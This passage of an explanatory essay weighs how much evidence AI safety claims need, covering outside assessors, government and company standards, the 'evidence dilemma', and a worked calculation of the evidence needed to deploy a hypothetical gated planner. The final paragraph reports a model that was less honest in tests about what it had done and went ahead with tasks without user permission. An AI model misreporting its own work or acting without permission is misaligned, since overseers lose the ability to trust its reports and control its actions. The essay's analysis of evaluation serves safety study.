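The terms limit what readers will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi approves of the assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that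 OpenAI's chief executive promised.

Outside critics can find dangers that a developer overlooked, but not those that nobody can foresee. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because an AI that surpasses people in unprecedented ways could do "unexpectable" things. thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines and doubts that following all of them would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a strong objection to claims that very capable AI will stay safe, but it matters much less for a planner in a parcel depot, where the possible harms are limited.

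### Standards in official use

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and supported by many governments, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. Because the field moves so fast, its 2024 interim edition cited some sources that had not been peer reviewed. It used other signs of quality instead, such as an original contribution, clearly described methods, stated limitations and a fair discussion of objections.

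The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is for companies that have to produce evidence. It is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code requires evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, carry over to conditions outside the test, and are reproducible. Testers must try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, and qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none.

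Neither standard depends on whether a journal accepted the work. A reader can look for the report's signs of quality in any paper on a safety design, and the code's requirements are a good checklist for an experiment. But the code applies to models that companies put on the market, and evaluators have nothing to test in a description such as the gated planner's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it handles risk under European and Californian law, likewise covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

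Companies also set their own rules that tie the evidence they need to what a model can do. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that OpenAI later proposed something similar for the whole industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare. Outsiders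 also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, so a threshold that relies on them has the same weakness as a safety case that only the developer has read.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

Demanding strong evidence takes time, and some people think the delay does more harm than good. Companies face this delay when they must prove that a system is safe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security requirements caused OpenAI significant costs and delays. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also complained that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind.

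Governments have the opposite problem when people expect them to prove that a system is dangerous before they act. If they act early on weak evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". MIRI would put the burden of proof on developers and have an approach stopped if its estimated total risk exceeds its expected benefits.

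Much of this dispute comes from treating a lack of evidence as evidence for one's own side. If nobody has tested a system, that is no reason to think it either dangerous or safe. The right choice in the meantime depends on which mistake would be easier to undo. A government can repeal a rule that makes companies report incidents, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Weak evidence of danger can therefore justify the reporting rule, while publishing the weights requires more than weak evidence of safety.

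People who propose safe AI designs sometimes argue that dangerous AI is coming so soon that there is no time to test the safe kind. Urgency is a good reason to pay for an outside test of the gated planner this month instead of next year, but it doesn't make the patent or the talk stronger evidence.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Kaur shows how to calculate the evidence that a decision needs from the costs of being wrong. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Deploying is then worthwhile only if the odds that the system is safe are at least *L* to 1, so

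required likelihood ratio = *L* / prior odds of safety.

If an unsafe deployment would be 100 times as bad as a delay, and the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the test results must be at least 100 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one to justify deployment. If a safe system has a failure rate of 1 in 200 and an unsafe one 1 in 100, reaching that ratio takes 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, it takes about 92,000.

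The same rule works for smaller decisions. The table applies it to the gated planner, for the reader who started at 2% and has now taken the patent and the experiment into account. The costs are assumed.

| Decision | Claim that matters | Cost of a wrong yes, compared with a wrong no | Probability needed | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full paper | The verifier resists attack | 1 to 200 | 0.5% | 4% |
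| Pay for a week of outside attacks | The verifier resists attack | 1 to 30 | 3% | 4% |
| Run the planner in a depot | The whole planner is safe there | 100 to 1 | 99% | 0.08% |

Reading the paper is clearly worthwhile, because it takes only an afternoon and a good safety design would be valuable. Paying for the attacks is less clearly worthwhile. A reader who started at 0.5% would now be at 1%, and should read the paper but not pay for the attacks. That reader could change their mind about paying if the proposers released the verifier, since the test would then cost less.

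The evidence so far is much too weak to justify running the planner in a depot. Even if the planner withstood the week of attacks, the probability that the whole planner is safe would rise to only 0.6%. Raising it to 99% would take further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 16,000. Most of that evidence would have to come from tests of the world model, the definition of harm, and all the parts running together.

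OpenAI made decisions of this kind in 2026. Help Net Security reports that in August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been less honest in tests than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and had gone ahead with tasks without the user's permission. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI still hoped to train later models from the same base.
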